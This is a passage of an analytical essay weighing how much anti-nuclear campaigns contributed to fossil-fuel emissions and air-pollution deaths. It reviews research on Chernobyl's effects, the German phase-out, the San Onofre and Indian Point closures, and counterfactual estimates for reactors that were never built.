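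Even if regulation caused half of the increase, protesters did not cause all of the regulation. Regulators also reacted to a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975 and to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Companies also made serious mistakes. Many started building with as little as 10 per cent of the design complete, and at Diablo Canyon an error with pipes, discovered in 1981, had largely disabled the earthquake protection. Some new rules were therefore worth their cost, and any campaigners who forced regulators to adopt them deserve credit.

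### Chernobyl, donors and miners

American utilities had stopped ordering reactors long before the Chernobyl accident of April 1986, but other countries were still building them. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) compares the growth of nuclear power before and after the accident in 34 countries. The average democracy in the sample added about one reactor a year before the accident, less than one every two years after it, and eventually none. Adjusted for national income or for each country's own trend, growth fell by 1.0 to 1.2 reactors a year in democracies and by about 0.3 in other countries.

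Chernobyl did not end reactor construction in the United States, although the economics blog Marginal Revolution, in *The Unseen Fallout* (2024), took the paper by Makarin and colleagues to show that it did. The paper counts reactors in operation. American reactors that opened in the late 1980s had usually been ordered by 1973, and every later order was cancelled, so the total would have stopped rising at about this time even without the accident. The count also falls when an old reactor closes. Csereklyei used a better measure, the capacity under construction, and still found that Chernobyl reduced building worldwide, while Three Mile Island did not. In some regions the effect wore off after ten to thirty years. Chernobyl therefore probably prevented some reactors from being built outside the United States, but fewer than the operating totals suggest.

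Makarin and colleagues think reactor construction slowed more in democracies because fossil fuel interests could exploit public fear there. An earlier version of their work, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023), reported a sharper slowdown in democracies with large fossil fuel reserves. Lobbying could explain this, but countries with plenty of coal also need reactors less.

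The 2024 paper looks for lobbying directly, using campaign donations and votes in Congress from 1979 to 2014. Donations by 381 fossil fuel companies rose by about 40 per cent relative to other firms' in the 1986 election cycle and were about 49 per cent higher over the next decade, though both estimates are only marginally statistically significant. Before Chernobyl, politicians who received more fossil fuel money were no less likely to vote for nuclear power. Afterwards, the same politician voted against it more often when those donations were larger, especially on close votes. But companies may have given money to politicians who were already changing their minds.

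Similarly, newspapers that had relied more on fossil fuel advertising before the accident printed more anti-nuclear articles after it. Those with twice the share of fossil fuel advertising printed over 20 per cent more of these articles on average. Fossil fuel companies did not increase their advertising, so editors may have been protecting income they already had.

The British evidence is more convincing on motive. Miners' unions openly sponsored some Labour members of Parliament, and after Chernobyl these members each gave about one extra anti-nuclear speech every eight months, while the average member gave one every four years. General concern for public safety is an unlikely explanation, because the miners' members did not talk more about hospitals, health or clean air, and members sponsored by other unions did not give more anti-nuclear speeches. But Parliament rarely voted on nuclear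 power, and Makarin and colleagues do not show that the speeches stopped any reactor.

They also estimate that the slowdown after Chernobyl led to the loss of 318 million years of life, 141 million of them in the United States. They used satellite measurements of haze between 2001 and 2020 to work out how the air in the nearest city changed when a nuclear plant opened. They converted this change into fine-particle pollution and then into life expectancy, which gave about 816,000 years of life saved per plant. They then multiplied by the 389 plants they calculate Chernobyl prevented (0.301 fewer per country per year × 34 countries × 38 years).

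Makarin and colleagues tell readers not to take the result literally, because the pollution data begin so long after the accident. A larger problem is that the calculation multiplies 389 reactors by 816,000, which is a figure for whole plants, many of which have several reactors. Another is that the American share assumes 173 missing plants, although the United States had already stopped ordering new ones. Fewer reactors probably did mean dirtier air, but the figure of 318 million is too unreliable to use.

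### If fossil fuel interests did much of the work

Coal companies and miners who campaigned against reactors were protecting their sales and jobs, so their opposition was not self-defeating. The more their campaigns reduced the number of reactors built, the less of the blame environmental groups deserve. Coal interests did not get the idea from environmentalists, since American mining companies, unions and railways were already lobbying against federal support for nuclear power in the 1960s.

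But donors and environmental groups may have needed each other. If fossil fuel money influenced votes only once the public was frightened, then people who had spent 15 years warning the public about reactors made that money more effective. If so, environmental groups helped the industries whose pollution they opposed, which strengthens the charge that their opposition to nuclear power was self-defeating.

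Neither of the gifts that Makarin and colleagues mention explains why environmental groups opposed reactors, though some critics suggest that fossil fuel companies bought the movement. An oil executive gave Friends of the Earth $200,000 in 1970, but David Brower was already turning against reactors before he founded the group. The Sierra Club accepted $25 million from an energy company between 2007 and 2010, but by then it had opposed reactors for more than 30 years.

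### France, South Korea and China

In the late 1970s and early 1980s, France built 900-megawatt reactors in 65 to 90 months each, and their costs rose only modestly. American plants completed in the 1960s had taken 40 to 60 months, but by the late 1970s construction routinely took 150 to 200. American overnight costs rose from roughly $1,000 per kilowatt to nearly $11,000 for the most expensive plants finished after Three Mile Island, in 2010 dollars. Pielke, who presents these figures, concludes that policy caused the American increase and that other policies could have avoided it.

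France also had protesters, and tens of thousands of them marched on the reactor site at Creys-Malville in 1977. But they faced a single state utility, Électricité de France, which built the same design repeatedly and answered to a central government. American opponents could take their case to several federal and state bodies, and the industry they faced had many utilities and four main reactor makers selling dozens of designs. The comparison is therefore better evidence about institutions than about the strength of feeling against nuclear power. Japan's government bought off much of the local opposition there with payments to towns, farmers and fishermen.

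In *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) dispute the French figures. They argue that the official audit left out €10 billion of engineering and other costs, and that with all the interest included the programme cost €106 billion, not €73 billion. That correction is large, but far too small to close the gap with American costs, which rose about tenfold. Their broader objection, which is harder to dismiss, is to Lovering and colleagues' conclusion that nuclear power has no built-in tendency to become more expensive. In Lovering and colleagues' own data for the modern era, costs fell over time only in South Korea, and those figures came from the country's nuclear utility and had not been independently audited.

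On these figures, South Korea's overnight cost fell from about $3,500 per kilowatt for a reactor begun in 1972 to $1,690 in 1997, then rose to between $1,760 and $2,060 for larger models. China's fell further, from about $5,180 per kilowatt for its first large imported plant to about $1,300 for its most recent reactors, according to a 2025 study by Liu, He, Qiu and Kammen that Pielke cites. They found that the share of Chinese-made parts, which cost about half as much as imported ones, predicted the cost of a plant better than anything else they measured.

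If the Korean and Chinese numbers are even roughly right, rising costs are not inevitable, and the American increase needs an explanation. Protest is one possibility. But China has cheap components, repeated designs and centralised control as well as very little room for protest, so we can't tell from its low costs how much protest alone would have added.

### Several causes at once

Johannes Ackva, a climate researcher at the charity Founders Pledge, thinks the movement did a great deal of harm to nuclear power. He argues that activists deliberately sought excessive regulation, which raised costs significantly. He also blames them for stigma, for an industry too defensive to innovate, and for the loss of research such as the Integral Fast Reactor, an experimental design that Senator John Kerry opposed. These effects would not show up in a comparison of building costs. But he also criticises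 people who assume that regulation was the only problem, and he doubts that anyone can measure each cause separately. Only about 30 countries have relevant experience, and they differ in their energy markets, resources, political systems and many other ways.

He suggests that causes may have worked only in combination. France may have kept building because it depended heavily on imported energy, had a centralised government and already had nuclear weapons, while the United States may have stopped because it had flat demand, scattered utilities, a trend towards deregulation and determined activists. If the American decline needed all four causes, it would not have happened without the activists, and assigning them a quarter of the blame would be meaningless. But if any two or three would have been enough, removing the activists would have changed little. Thirty countries are too few to tell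 these possibilities apart.

The effect of opposition probably differed from plant to plant. Weak demand was usually enough to explain why a utility ordered a reactor in 1974 and soon cancelled it. Opponents mattered more to plants that were half built in the 1970s, when each year of delay was expensive, and their effect is clearest where voters or politicians made the decision. Austrians voted narrowly in 1978 not to start a finished reactor at Zwentendorf. By the same year California had banned new reactors, apart from four already under construction, on the grounds that nobody knew what storing their waste would cost. Benson doubts that companies would have built many more in California even without the ban. But San Diego Gas & Electric lobbied hard for an exemption, so at least one utility still wanted to build a reactor.

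## What happened to emissions and health when working reactors were closed?

When working reactors closed in Germany, California and New York, fossil fuels supplied most of the replacement power at first. Economists have studied the German and Californian closures closely, but the evidence from New York is rougher. Closures are easier to study than cancelled plans because a working reactor has an operating record. Researchers know how much power the grid lost and when, and can look for the plants that made up the difference. If a reactor was never built, nobody can know when it would have opened or how well it would have run. Closures also avoid the dispute about construction costs, because somebody has already paid for the plant. But the reactors closed for different reasons, and campaigners influenced some of the decisions much more than others.

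### Germany's decisions of 2000, 2010 and 2011

Gerhard Schröder's coalition of Social Democrats and Greens took office in 1998. Over the next two years it banned new reactors and reached an agreement with the owners of the existing ones to close them all by about 2022. *German energy transition (Energiewende) and what politicians can learn* describes the remaining operating years as a form of compensation, since the owners avoided immediate closure. In 2010 Angela Merkel's centre-right government changed the deal and let the newest reactors run into the 2030s.

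The Fukushima accident began on 11 March 2011. About 250,000 Germans joined protests in the following weeks, and the government, which faced state elections that month, took eight older reactors offline almost immediately. By the end of May it had decided to close those eight for good and the other nine by 2022. The phase-out had 85 per cent support in parliament, according to Energy Innovation's *A Tale of Two Countries*, a sympathetic account of German policy. The last three reactors closed on 15 April 2023, a few months late because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

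Nothing had gone wrong with the German reactors or their finances in 2011. The closures are therefore a good test of how shutting down reactors affects emissions and health, because later changes in the power market did not cause them.

### What replaced the German reactors

Between 2010 and 2017, Germany's renewable capacity rose from 52 to 112 gigawatts, while output from coal stayed roughly level. These figures alone don't show that renewables replaced the reactors, because coal output might have fallen if the reactors had kept running. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019) estimated how each power plant would have operated without the closures.

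They trained a machine-learning algorithm on about 4.5 million hourly records from 2015 to 2017 to predict a plant's output from electricity demand, weather, fuel costs and the availability of other plants. They treated each border connection as another power plant so that the model would also capture imports and exports. Then they ran the model twice for every hour from 2010 to 2017, once with the closures and once with the closed reactors still running at an average of 80 per cent of capacity. The difference between the two runs is their estimate of the closures' effect. On data held back from training, the model explained 61 per cent of the hourly variation in how hard plants ran and 93 per cent of the variation in annual averages, which matter more here.

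The closures removed an average of 53.2 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal plants produced 28.5 terawatt-hours more than they otherwise would have, and gas plants 8.3 more. Germany remained a net exporter of electricity, but its net exports fell by 10.2 terawatt-hours. Most of the rest came from lignite, a soft brown coal.

German power plants emitted 36.3 million tonnes more carbon dioxide a year as a result, an increase of 13 per cent. That figure excludes any emissions from fuel that neighbouring countries burned to replace the lost German exports. The extra air pollution killed more than 1,100 people a year, and hard coal accounted for about 80 per cent of the harm. That is roughly 31 deaths per terawatt-hour of extra hard coal power, not far from the 24.6 that Our World in Data gives for coal. At Our World in Data's rate for nuclear power, the reactors would have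 killed one or two people a year if they had stayed open.

Jarvis and colleagues also asked how likely an accident would have to be to justify the phase-out. They put the phase-out's total cost at about $250 billion over 21 years, and give $750 billion as the highest estimate for Fukushima. The phase-out would therefore break even only if Germany had a one-in-three chance of a Fukushima-sized accident in that time. One pessimistic estimate they cite puts the chance of such an accident somewhere in the world at 50 per cent every 60 years. Germany had less than 4 per cent of the world's reactors, so its own risk would be about 1 per cent over the 21 years. Someone very averse to catastrophe might still prefer the phase-out, but would be accepting many near-certain deaths from smoke to avoid a small chance of disaster.

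The closures also raised wholesale electricity prices by 3.9 per cent, though anti-nuclear campaigners had never promised cheap power.

### Why the cost estimate fell from $12 billion to €3–8 billion

The 2019 working paper put the total cost of the phase-out at $12.2 billion a year. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) later published the study in an economics journal under the same title and gave a range of €3 to €8 billion. At 2017 exchange rates, $12.2 billion was worth about €11 billion, so the change of currency explains only a little of the difference.

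Most of the rest probably comes from how the economists counted and valued deaths. The working paper valued each of the 1,100 lives lost to air pollution at $7.9 million, which added up to $8.7 billion of the total. Valuing each life at $3 million instead reduced the total to $6.4 billion. As a check, the economists also estimated the pollution from air monitors near power plants instead of from the plants' reported emissions. This method counted only people living within 20 kilometres of a plant and put the cost of the deaths at $4.3 billion, or about 540 deaths a year. Either change alone would bring the total within the published range.

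The two changes affect the argument about campaigners differently, because a lower value per life reduces the estimated monetary cost but not the number of deaths, while the monitor-based estimate halves the number of deaths. The evidence therefore supports a range of several hundred to a little over a thousand deaths a year more firmly than it supports exactly 1,100.

The estimate for carbon hardly changed. Loiacono, Rizzo and Secomandi (2025) report in *Nuclear phase-out* that the published version used data up to 2019 and found that carbon dioxide emissions rose by roughly 11 per cent.

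Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues (2025) estimate in a preprint, *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, that Germany could have avoided 230 million tonnes of emissions and 5,800 deaths by keeping all 17 of its reactors open. Averaged over 2011 to 2023, that is about 19 million tonnes and 480 deaths a year, roughly half the annual figures in the 2019 working paper, even though more reactors had closed by the end of the period. They also calculate that fossil fuels would have supplied 26.6 per cent of Germany's electricity in 2023 instead of 46.9 per cent. This difference of 20 percentage points is nearly as large as the whole nuclear share before 2011, so they must be assuming that the reactors would have displaced mostly fossil fuels and very little wind or solar power.

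### Did renewables close the gap?

Defenders of the phase-out reply that the extra emissions were temporary. Gawel and Strunz, in *Why Germany’s decision to phase out nuclear power is smart economics*, argue that in the long run Germany can afford to replace both nuclear power and fossil fuels with renewables. The best evidence for the temporary effect comes from Loiacono and colleagues, who compared Germany with a "synthetic Germany", an average of other European countries with reactors, weighted to match Germany's emissions and economy before 2011. Czechia made up 52 per cent of it and the Netherlands 31 per cent, with smaller shares for France, Sweden and Spain.

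Until 2010, emissions per person in the real Germany and the synthetic one followed almost the same path. After 2011 the real Germany emitted more carbon dioxide per person, and the gap stayed large until 2017. It then narrowed and had almost vanished by 2021. A slight gap reappeared in 2022 and 2023, but it was within the normal range of error. The data cover only eight and a half months after the final closures, so they provide little evidence about the effect of losing the last three reactors.

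WePlanet, a campaign group that supports nuclear power, blames the German Greens for locking in "at least a decade of higher emissions". The synthetic comparison supports about six years of clearly higher emissions. Germany's emissions were level with synthetic Germany's by 2021, but this shows only that Germany had caught up with its neighbours. The closures may still have been adding carbon. Germany had built more renewables than the countries in the blend, and if it would have built them anyway, keeping its reactors running would have put its emissions well below synthetic Germany's.

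The phase-out may have led Germany to build some extra renewable capacity. Germany had guaranteed prices for renewable power since 2000, so most investors didn't need the closures to make a wind farm profitable. But after the 2011 decision, the government raised its 2020 target for the renewable share of electricity from 30 to 35 per cent. Jarvis and colleagues recalculated the damage on the assumption that the phase-out caused all of that increase, about 30 terawatt-hours a year once complete. The estimated climate damage fell by a little over a quarter, the damage from air pollution by about an eighth, and the total cost from $12.2 billion to $10.4 billion a year. Their data end in 2017, before the extra renewables would have been fully built, so the reduction would be larger in later years. The calculation also leaves out the effect of German subsidies on the price of solar panels in other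 countries.

The synthetic comparison assumes that German policy did not affect emissions in the other countries, but Germany trades electricity with most of them. If Dutch or Czech coal plants generated more to replace German power, synthetic Germany's emissions rose too, and the measured gap is too small. The gap could also be too large, because the emissions include those from cars and heating. When Loiacono and colleagues repeated the analysis with a related method, the increase up to 2017 was statistically significant for oil but not for coal. German power stations burn very little oil, so some of the gap may be unrelated to the reactor closures.

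Forecasts also differ. Loiacono and colleagues cite a 2014 model by Knopf and others in which running the reactors until 2038 would have saved only 45 to 70 million tonnes in total. Jarvis and colleagues' estimate for the first eight to ten closures exceeds that amount within two years. Their estimate is the better guide to the years it covers because they based it on how plants actually ran, whereas the model calculated the cheapest way to meet demand over several decades.

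### The European cap on emissions

Another reply is that the closures could not have raised Europe's total emissions. Since 2005, power plants and large factories in the European Union have needed a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and the EU limits the number of permits. Suppose a German coal plant burns more coal because a reactor has closed, and has to buy a million extra permits. The price of permits rises until other companies, perhaps a Polish power plant and a Spanish cement works, find it cheaper to cut their combined emissions by a million tonnes, which offsets the increase in Germany.

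This works only if the number of permits is truly fixed and companies eventually use all of them. Neither was true after 2011. The recession had left companies with far more permits than they needed, and by 2013 the surplus was about two billion. From 2012 to 2017 a permit usually cost less than €10, which gave other companies little reason to cut emissions in response to German demand.

Companies can save spare permits for later, so the extra German emissions might still have forced cuts elsewhere in the 2020s. But from 2019 the EU moved some of the surplus permits into a reserve, and in 2023 it cancelled about 2.5 billion of the permits held there. If German plants had burned less coal in the 2010s, the surplus would have been larger, and the EU would probably have cancelled more permits. By this reasoning, a good part of the roughly 250 million extra tonnes that Germany emitted between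 2011 and 2017 really added to Europe's total, though nobody can say exactly how much. Cuts elsewhere offset more of the extra emissions when permits are scarce and the reserve is not absorbing any.

If the cap cancels out the effect of closing a reactor, as some defenders of the phase-out argue, it also cancels out the effect of building a wind farm, because the permits the wind farm saves let somebody else emit more. Germany's spending on renewables would then not have reduced Europe's emissions in the short run.

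The cap limits carbon dioxide, but most of the deaths come from soot, sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, which do most of their harm in the region where the coal is burned. If a Polish coal plant cuts back to free up permits, people nearby breathe cleaner air, which would offset some of the German deaths. But the cut might as easily come from a remote factory or a switch to a less carbon-intensive fuel, so the scheme does not ensure that lives saved elsewhere equal those lost in Germany.

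### San Onofre

The San Onofre plant, on the coast between Los Angeles and San Diego, supplied about 8 per cent of California's electricity. In January 2012 its operators shut down one reactor after finding a small leak in a steam generator, where heat from the reactor boils water for the turbine. The other reactor was already offline for refuelling. Inspectors then found premature wear in thousands of tubes in both reactors' steam generators. Southern California Edison, the plant's operator and main owner, proposed restarting one reactor at reduced power, but eight months later the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had still not decided whether to allow it. In June 2013 the company retired the plant.

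The company decided to close San Onofre mainly because of defective equipment. Campaigners may have played a part at the end, because Friends of the Earth had petitioned for a public hearing before any restart, which would have delayed it. *Closure of San Onofre Nuclear Power Plant Increased Emissions in California*, from the pro-nuclear Breakthrough Institute, emphasises the long opposition to the plant, but the question of a restart arose only because of the worn tubes.

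California's gas plants generated about 2.6 terawatt-hours more per month in 2012 than in 2011, while nuclear output fell by only 1.5. Gas output rose by more than nuclear output fell because 2012 was also a dry year, and the state's dams produced about 1.3 terawatt-hours less per month. A simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed the effects of the drought to the reactors. Davis and Hausman (2015), in *Market Impacts of a Nuclear Power Plant Closure*, avoided this by subtracting the output of dams and renewables from demand, then estimating how much each plant normally produced at each level of the demand that remained. They could then predict which plants would start up if the grid needed another 2,150 megawatts, San Onofre's full capacity.

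The plants that replaced San Onofre's output were mostly Californian gas plants. Davis and Hausman estimate that the closure added 9 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in the first 12 months and $350 million to the cost of generating power. Keeping San Onofre staffed and maintained had cost about as much, so closing it probably made sense for the owners. It is less clear that it made sense for everyone else once the climate damage, which they value at nearly $320 million, is included. A cap could not have offset the emissions because California's permit scheme had not yet begun, as they point out in an article for VoxEU.

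San Onofre is therefore good evidence about what replaces a reactor that suddenly stops, but it does little to support criticism of the people who campaigned to stop it.

### Indian Point

Campaigners and politicians had a much larger role in closing Indian Point, about 25 miles north of Midtown Manhattan. Its owner, Entergy, had been seeking 20-year licence renewals for the plant's two remaining reactors since 2007. New York State challenged the renewals, citing environmental concerns and the danger of an accident so close to the city. In January 2017 Entergy settled with the state and Riverkeeper, an environmental group that defends the Hudson River, and agreed to close the plant early. One reactor shut in April 2020 and the other in April 2021. According to the Energy Information Administration (EIA) in *New York's Indian Point nuclear power plant closes after 59 years* (2021), low electricity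 prices and rising costs also influenced Entergy's decision. The company might therefore have closed the plant eventually, though it had spent a decade seeking permission to keep running it.

Andrew Cuomo, then governor of New York, had fought the Indian Point nuclear plant for decades and argued that nobody could evacuate New York City after an accident. That worry was reasonable, but the state had no comparable source of clean power ready near the city. Three gas plants with a combined capacity of 1,818 megawatts opened in the three years before the final closure, compared with about 2,000 megawatts at Indian Point.

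New York's emissions from electricity rose by 22 per cent between 2019 and 2022, according to French (2025), in *Cuomo’s Indian Point shutdown haunts NYC’s electric mix*. 2019 was the last full year with both Indian Point reactors running, and 2022 was the first with neither. Gas produced 41 per cent of the state's electricity in 2015, by EIA figures, and 39 per cent in 2017, but more than 50 per cent in 2023, as Dever reports in *Autopsy of a Perfect Policy Failure*. In the area around New York City, gas and oil supplied 89 per cent of the power generated in 2021, according to grid operator data in the American Nuclear Society's *Stats show that closing Indian Point was a “mistake” for New York*.

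These are still before-and-after comparisons, without a correction like Davis and Hausman's for the Californian drought, so the closure may not explain the whole 22 per cent. A rough calculation suggests that it could explain a lot of it. Two gigawatts of nuclear capacity running 90 per cent of the time produce about 15.8 terawatt-hours a year, and generating that much from gas emits 6 to 8 million tonnes on the UNECE figures. The harm to health was probably much smaller than in Germany, because gas is far less deadly than coal.

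Before Indian Point's final closure, PSE Healthy Energy (2020), a research institute, compared the plant's output with the growth of renewables and energy efficiency across New York to see whether the state could avoid an increase in emissions. That is a sensible way to forecast the state's total emissions, but it can't show that closing the plant would be harmless, because some of that growth might have happened even if the plant had stayed open.

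### Diablo Canyon's reprieve

Diablo Canyon, the plant whose site had divided the Sierra Club in the 1960s, also came close to closing. In June 2016 its owner, PG&E, agreed with labour unions and environmental groups, including Friends of the Earth and the Natural Resources Defense Council, to close the two reactors when their licences expired in 2024 and 2025. PG&E expected to need less of the plant's power as customers moved to other suppliers and solar farms met more of the midday demand. The agreement called for replacing the plant with efficiency and carbon-free sources, so on paper it answered the usual objection to closures.

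California then ran short of power during a heatwave in August 2020, and the grid operator ordered rolling blackouts. State officials began to doubt that enough clean capacity would be ready in time. In September 2022 the legislature voted to keep the reactors open until 2029 and 2030 and offered PG&E a loan of up to $1.4 billion.

California had eight years' notice that Diablo Canyon was due to close, far more time to prepare than when it lost San Onofre's power within a month. But the state had already committed to building large amounts of solar power and storage, and would have had to build even more to replace Diablo Canyon. Diablo Canyon is about as large as San Onofre, so closing it suddenly and replacing it with gas could have added roughly 9 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in the first year.

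### How much of the German harm was due to protest?

Politicians who closed reactors under public pressure might have closed them without it. One rough estimate, from a brief comparison of several protest movements, is that protests raised the chance of Germany's phase-out by 10 to 30 percentage points. If the chance would otherwise have been 50 per cent, for example, protests raised it to between 60 and 80 per cent. Multiplying the measured harm by that increase gives the expected harm due to the protests. The table uses the 2019 figures from Jarvis and colleagues.

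| Annual harm from the closures | Total | If protests added 10 points | If protests added 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from air pollution | 1,100 | 110 | 330 |
| Carbon dioxide | 36.3 million tonnes | 3.6 million tonnes | 10.9 million tonnes |
| Total cost | $12.2 billion | $1.2 billion | $3.7 billion |

At the lower estimate of 540 deaths a year, the protests' share would be about 54 to 162. These figures are averages over the possible outcomes, because the protests either tipped the decision and so led to all of the harm, or made no difference.

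The 10 to 30 points are a guess based on only a few hours' research on each movement, and they cover only the marches of 2011. The figure for the whole movement should be higher. Germany had already passed one phase-out law before the marches, which the Green party, itself a product of the anti-nuclear movement, had helped write. Without the movement, there might have been no such law or party, and Merkel's government could have responded to Fukushima with safety checks, as France did. If the figure for the whole movement was 60 points, the movement's expected share would be 660 deaths and 22 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

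## How much extra carbon came from reactors that were never built?

The failure to build new reactors probably led to far more carbon emissions than Germany's closures did, but nobody knows how much more. Researchers have to assume what each missing reactor would have cost, whether anyone would have needed its power and which fuel it would have displaced. Changing any of these assumptions can halve or double the answer. The best-known estimates also don't isolate the effect of anti-nuclear campaigns. They cover all the emissions that nuclear power avoided, or all those it would have avoided if it had kept growing.

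### What existing reactors saved

In *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (2013), the NASA climate scientists Kharecha and Hansen estimated the emissions and deaths prevented by reactors that did run. They took the world's nuclear output for each year from 1971 to 2009 and assumed that coal and gas plants had produced it instead. Coal replaced every reactor that ran more than 65 per cent of the time and gas replaced the rest, so the substitute was about 95 per cent coal. They estimated that, compared with those plants, nuclear power prevented 64 billion tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions and 1.84 million deaths, while causing about 4,900 deaths. Fossil fuels emitted about 840 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over the same period.

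If gas had replaced all the reactors, the same emission and death rates would give only about 36 billion tonnes and 180,000 deaths. Kharecha and Hansen defend assuming coal by pointing out that companies built most reactors before 1990, while gas plants efficient enough to run around the clock arrived only in the early 1990s. That is convincing for the 1970s and 1980s, but less so for the 2000s. The number of deaths is also much less certain than the tonnage, because their death rate for coal could be too high or too low by a factor of about four.

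The energy policy researcher Benjamin Sovacool and others objected that the calculation treats nuclear power as the only major alternative to fossil fuels. Kharecha and Hansen denied assuming this in a reply later that year. The objection is weak for the past, since wind, solar and other renewables apart from dams supplied only 2 per cent of the world's electricity even in the 2000s. It matters more for their projection that reactors could prevent another 80 to 240 billion tonnes by 2050. They call those figures upper limits because renewables could prevent some of those emissions instead.

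At the same rates, a 1-gigawatt reactor running 90 per cent of the time for 30 years would prevent about 230 million tonnes of emissions if it replaced mostly coal, or 130 million if it replaced gas. If campaigners stopped even ten such reactors worldwide that companies would otherwise have built and run, they added 1.3 to 2.3 billion tonnes, several times the roughly 250 million tonnes that the German closures added between 2011 and 2017.

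### If the early growth had continued

In *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, Lang (2017) considered a scenario in which the early growth of nuclear power never stalled. His cost estimates rest on the learning rate, the percentage by which costs fall each time the total capacity ever built doubles, which he calculated by fitting a power law to costs and capacity. American costs fell by 23 per cent per doubling until construction had started on a total of about 32 gigawatts worldwide, in the late 1960s. After that, American costs nearly doubled with each doubling of global capacity.

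By 2015 builders had started 497 gigawatts, almost four more doublings. Lang calculates that at the early learning rate, the cost would have fallen from about $1,000 per kilowatt to $349, against an actual American cost of $3,881. The $349 figure is hard to believe. Lang cites South Korea as evidence that fast learning can last, but the cheapest Korean reactor in the data he used cost $1,690 per kilowatt.

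Lang estimates emissions under two scenarios for how many reactors companies would have built. In one, the world keeps building after 1985 at 30 gigawatts a year, close to the historical peak, and has 1,096 gigawatts running in 2015 instead of the actual 383. In the other, construction keeps accelerating as it did from 1960 to 1976, and capacity reaches 2,366 gigawatts. The first and last rows of the table are Lang's own results, and the others change one of his assumptions at a time.

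| Scenario | Emissions avoided (billion tonnes) | Deaths avoided (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth, replacing coal | 69 | 4.2 |
| The same, but replacing gas | 42 | 0.3 |
| The same, but half the power displaces no fossil fuel | 35 | 2.1 |
| The same, with Our World in Data's death rate for coal | 69 | 1.7 |
| Accelerating growth, replacing coal and then gas | 174 | 9.5 |

Lang keeps electricity demand at its historical level, which he considers cautious because cheaper power would have led people to use more. But extra demand would also have absorbed some of the nuclear power, leaving less to displace coal. He points out that his accelerating scenario agrees with forecasts from the 1970s, but this is weak support because official forecasters then greatly overestimated demand.

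Lang did not study why growth stalled, though he suspects that public fear, which protesters encouraged, was a root cause. If opposition caused a tenth of the shortfall in his steady scenario, it added about 7 billion tonnes with coal as the substitute, or 4 billion with gas. If it caused half, the figures are 35 and 21 billion. A tenth seems more realistic, since weak demand would have stopped many of the reactors in that scenario anyway.

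### What if Germany had spent the money on reactors?

Estimates for a single country over a shorter period require less guesswork. *What if Germany had invested in nuclear power?* (Emblemsvåg, 2024) compares Germany's energy policy from 2002 to 2022 with two alternatives. In the cheaper one, Germany keeps the reactors it had in 2002 and builds no wind or solar power. Emissions are about the same as under the actual policy, because those reactors could have produced 186 terawatt-hours a year, and wind and solar produced 182 in 2022.

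In the other alternative, Germany also builds new reactors, at a pace scaled from China's. The first opens in 2010 and the last in 2019, and together they double the nuclear output. Emblemsvåg bases the reactors' cost and size on an average of two projects: Olkiluoto 3 in Finland, which took more than 16 years and cost three times its budget, and Barakah in the United Arab Emirates, where a Korean company built four reactors in 12 years. Germany would then have generated 59 terawatt-hours from fossil fuels in 2022 instead of 216.

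This is a 73 per cent cut in electricity from fossil fuels, not in Germany's total emissions, though Emblemsvåg describes it as a cut in emissions. On the UNECE figures for gas and coal, the missing 157 terawatt-hours would have emitted 63 to 172 million tonnes, or 8 to 23 per cent of Germany's 746 million tonnes that year.

Germany could have made most of that cut without building new reactors. Its remaining reactors generated about 33 terawatt-hours in 2022. If Germany had kept all its 2002 reactors and still built its wind and solar farms, it would have had about 150 terawatt-hours more low-carbon power, nearly as much as the whole cut in Emblemsvåg's building programme. His first alternative shows no climate benefit only because he removes the wind and solar farms.

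His cost figures are much weaker. He puts spending at €696 billion for the actual policy and €364 billion for the nuclear programme, which would have saved €332 billion. Wietschel, Breitschopf and colleagues showed in *Critical response to the scientific article "What if Germany had invested in nuclear power?"* that he had counted much of the spending twice. He added €309 billion in subsidies to the €387 billion that owners spent on wind and solar plants, although the subsidies helped to pay for those plants.

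Without the subsidies, the saving shrinks to €23 billion. Wietschel and colleagues also think he overstated investment in wind power in 2002 by a factor of about four, and correcting that could eliminate the remaining saving. He also left out interest, which adds most to the cost of plants that take a long time to build. But he didn't count the new power lines and backup plants that wind and solar need. The correction does less damage to the case for keeping the old reactors. He estimates that running them for 20 years would have cost €91 billion, far less than the €387 billion that owners spent on wind and solar.

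### Do countries with reactors emit less?

All these estimates assume that reactors displace fossil fuels. Sovacool and colleagues (2020) questioned that assumption in *Differences in carbon emissions reduction between countries pursuing renewable electricity versus nuclear power*, using data from 123 countries. They compared the shares of each country's electricity that came from nuclear and from renewables with its carbon dioxide emissions per person a few years later, adjusting for national income. Countries with more renewable power had significantly lower emissions, but countries with more nuclear power did not. Countries with more of one also tended to have less of the other, and the researchers took this as a sign that the two crowd each other out.

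If they were right, building the missing reactors might not have lowered emissions. But only 30 of the countries had nuclear power, and Fell, Gilbert and colleagues (2020), in *Reply to "Differences in carbon emissions reduction between countries pursuing renewable electricity versus nuclear power"*, pointed out that such a small sample can easily fail to detect a real effect. When they reran the comparison for those 30 countries, using averages over 1990 to 2004, their estimate for nuclear power was −0.037, where a negative number means lower emissions. The margin of error runs from about −0.09 to +0.02, which includes both zero and −0.072, the estimate for renewables in the same countries. The data therefore could not show that nuclear power had no effect, or a smaller one than renewables.

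The result also depended on a few poor countries, where emissions per person are low because of poverty, regardless of how electricity is generated. After Fell and colleagues removed the seven poorest, the estimates were −0.072 for nuclear power and −0.068 for renewables. They then followed each country from year to year between 1990 and 2014, which removes the effect of permanent differences such as rivers or coal reserves. Emissions from electricity and heat fell as either source grew. The estimated effect was somewhat larger for renewables, but both were clear. *Nature Energy*, which had published the original paper, ran a version of the reply as *Nuclear power and renewable energy are both associated with national decarbonization* (2022).

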